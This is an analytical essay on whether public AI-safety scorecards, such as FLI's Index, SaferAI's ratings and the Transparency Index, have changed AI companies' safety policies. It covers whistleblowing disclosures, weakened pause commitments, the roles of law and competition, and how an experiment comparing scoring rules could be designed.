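Before hosting the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the UK government published 42 good practices for AI companies, and six companies released their safety policies at its request. In Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues' *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, fifteen researchers gave each company up to two points per practice. Anthropic scored highest, at 82%. Google DeepMind (75%) and OpenAI (74%) lost points mainly because they hadn't yet published a policy for scaling up their models responsibly. OpenAI published one in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024.

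Criticism didn't cause OpenAI and Google DeepMind to start work on their policies, although the dates alone make the scorecard look like a success. The review reports that both companies were already preparing them. OpenAI had announced a team to lead the work, and Google DeepMind had told the government that its own work was under way. Criticism might have speeded the companies up or affected what they wrote.

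Whistleblowing policies are a similar case. In the summer of 2025, the AI Safety Index found that only OpenAI had published its full policy, and it recommended that Anthropic do the same. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had done so. A scorecard is more likely to influence a company when, as here, it recommends publishing a specific document that is easy to produce and of a kind that a competitor already publishes.

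Campaigners were also asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and from January 2026 California required large developers to give employees a way to report dangers anonymously. OpenAI had published its policy after journalists revealed that it had pressed departing employees to sign restrictive agreements. The scorecard may have helped persuade Anthropic to publish its policy, but no public evidence shows how much it helped.

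Google DeepMind and Meta gave a more limited response, sharing some details in the survey or publishing related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. The Future of Life Institute sees real progress in this area, including several reporting channels and some protection against retaliation. But even the leading policies scored at or near zero on how companies would investigate a report and check that the system worked. Setting up investigations and checks would cost more than setting up a hotline.

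A public audit of face recognition systems provides better evidence that companies may improve a product after a bad result. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii worked much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, a second audit found that all three companies had greatly reduced the differences. It also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found differences about as large as those in the other three companies' systems in 2017.

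Bommasani and colleagues cite this as a model for studying the effects of an index. The two untested companies serve as a comparison group, because their systems should have improved too if better technology or general public concern had been enough. But two companies are a small group, and they may have differed from the others in other ways. The auditors had also measured something that anyone could retest and that engineers knew how to improve, which is true of few items on AI safety scorecards.

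### Weaker promises

Companies were answering more questions, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. OpenAI's updated framework also allowed it to adjust its requirements if competitors acted differently. One reviewer said that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

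Scorecards gave companies little reason to avoid these changes. On SaferAI's scale, the item about stopping work counts for 3.25% of the total, and Anthropic had earned half of that. Losing it all would have taken away about 1.6 of the company's 34 points. This might have put Anthropic just behind OpenAI, a small penalty compared with the cost of halting work on a new model. In FLI's Index, reviewers criticised Anthropic's retreat, but the company still had the best overall grade and the best grade for its safety framework, a B-.

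Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. xAI dropped its commitment to outside testing. It had also promised in February 2025 to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August it said only that it "may" do so. Stelling and colleagues show that Google DeepMind made several passages of its framework less specific between versions 2.0 and 3.0.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
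|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Four kinds of evidence, including attempts at misuse | "Post-market monitoring" |
| Speeding up AI research | A substantial acceleration, such as twice the rate of 2020–2024 | A substantial acceleration from historical rates |
| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | The "appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors | No provision | The company may consider how much risk its model adds compared with competitors' models |

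SaferAI lowered Google DeepMind's scores on several items because the company's wording had become vaguer. SaferAI had been rating companies publicly since 2024, so Google DeepMind could have known this would happen. Either it thought the changes were worth a lower score, or it didn't consider the score.

A weaker text doesn't prove that a company has become less careful. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might improve its internal process while simplifying the public description, or might have learned that an earlier threshold was badly chosen. They found no clear justification for the changes by Google DeepMind and xAI, but Anthropic explained at length why it had removed its pause commitment.

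Companies might also have weakened their promises sooner or further without the scorecards, and the available evidence can't rule this out. But public scoring wasn't enough to hold four companies to the promises that would have been most burdensome to keep.

### Law, competition and incidents

Laws and agreements between governments and companies explain some of the changes better than scores do. At the Seoul summit, companies pledged to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and G42 published theirs that month and xAI published a draft, although no scorecard had set a deadline then.

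Z.ai and Mistral also made the pledge, but according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), neither had published a framework by June 2026. Nor had DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, and FLI recommended that all four do so. The five companies in the Index that do have frameworks all belong to American groups. Each of them published a framework or a draft before California's law passed, so the law can't be why they first did so. It may explain why all five have updated their frameworks since. FLI notes that the newer versions are fuller and that they appeared as deadlines in Europe and America approached.

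Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework suggests that the law influenced the company more than scorecards did. The new version added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. The EU's Code of Practice names this as a systemic risk, and Wan and colleagues cite the addition as evidence that the Code affects what companies write. SaferAI also rewards companies for covering more risks, so both the law and the scorecard favoured this change. But SaferAI also rewards precise thresholds and named committees, and the same revision removed some of these. This is only one document, and the company may have had other reasons for each change.

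The Transparency Index may have its greatest effect through legislation. Wan and colleagues say policymakers drew on the 2023 edition for the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act and for a bill in the US Congress. One of the Index's leaders, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the Code of Practice. If a scorer persuades lawmakers to require a disclosure, companies may make that disclosure to comply with the law, without ever looking at their scores.

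This overlap will make the Index's direct effect harder to measure. The 2025 edition deliberately matches some of its items on training data to the summary that EU law requires companies to publish. Wan and colleagues expect the law to raise scores on these items from 2026, and that could happen even if companies ignored the Index.

Competition is the most obvious cause of the weaker pause pledges, since several companies now make their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. If one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking their own policies. One of FLI's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Scorecards are supposed to push competition the other way, with each company trying to match the best. That may have happened with whistleblowing policies, which require little sacrifice, but it hasn't happened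 with pauses, where a company that keeps its promise could lose its lead.

Accidents and lawsuits can change a company's conduct and its score at the same time. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. In December, FLI's reviewers recommended that OpenAI do more to prevent suicides and psychosis among its users. If OpenAI adds further protections, an observer might credit the scorecard, but the lawsuit came first and threatened it with far greater losses.

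### What scorers and companies say

The people who publish scorecards generally believe that the scorecards have some influence. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that their index "likely contributes" to greater transparency, alongside other causes. They also say that companies seldom reveal why they change their practices. By 2025 the team could cite internal procedures that companies had developed to prepare reports for the index, which are more specific evidence than Tegmark's remark about internal discussions.

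It is hard to find a company that publicly credits a scorecard with a change in its safety work, though companies explain at length why they won't disclose something. This is weak evidence either way, because a company has little reason to admit that outsiders had to push it, and an employee who used a bad score to win an internal argument would probably not say so in public.

Interviews can provide some evidence of whether scores changed what companies did. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Kogen of the Ranking Digital Rights index, which scores technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression. Kogen read the index's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. Researchers doing a similar study of AI companies could ask who reads the scores,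 whether anyone's targets depend on them, and which changes were already planned. They would still need to check the answers against dated documents, because both scorers and companies may remember events in ways that flatter themselves.

### Whether the evidence separates one scoring rule from another

There is very little evidence on whether partial credit, cut-offs, all-or-nothing items or weights work best. Companies responded most strongly in 2024, when transparency rose under all-or-nothing items. But scores were low in 2023 under the same items. The scorers had since begun asking companies directly for evidence and discussing their answers with them, so the rise shows the effect of that change. It might have been just as large with partial credit.

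Changes to companies' safety frameworks don't show whether scoring rules affect behaviour either. SaferAI gives partial credit for precise wording, but two companies still made their wording vaguer. This shows that the reward was too small to prevent the changes, which could have happened under any rule with the same stakes. There is also no sign that companies just below one of FLI's grade boundaries tried harder than the rest, but such an effect would be almost impossible to see with only nine companies and a panel whose judgements nobody can predict exactly.

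The effect of weights is slightly easier to assess. Companies have responded mainly on items that are easy for them, such as surveys and policy documents, and very little on existential safety, although that domain counts for a sixth of FLI's score. This matches the basic model, in which the effort a company puts into an item depends on how many points it earns relative to how hard it is. But companies that ignored the scorecards would probably also do the easy things first.

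Comparing whole scorecards won't settle the matter. Between 2024 and 2025, the changes in the nine returning companies' Transparency Index scores had a standard deviation of about 21 points. Suppose researchers applied one rule to six companies and a different rule to six others. The standard error of the difference between the two groups would be

21 × √(1/6 + 1/6) ≈ 12 points

so one rule would have to outperform the other by roughly 24 points before anyone could be reasonably confident that the difference was real.

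Scorers could learn more by varying the rule between items. The Transparency Index could choose 50 of its 100 items at random, offer partial credit on those, and keep the others all-or-nothing. After a year, it would judge every answer by one common standard to see which items companies had improved. With 13 companies there would be 650 answers under each rule. If each answer either meets the standard or doesn't, the standard error of the difference would be at most

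√(0.25/650 + 0.25/650) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

so a difference of 6 points would be large enough to notice. Answers from the same company tend to rise and fall together, but each company would face both rules, which removes much of that problem. The experiment would still measure only disclosure. To find out whether a rule makes AI systems safer, scorers would need outcomes they could test again independently, as the face recognition auditors did.
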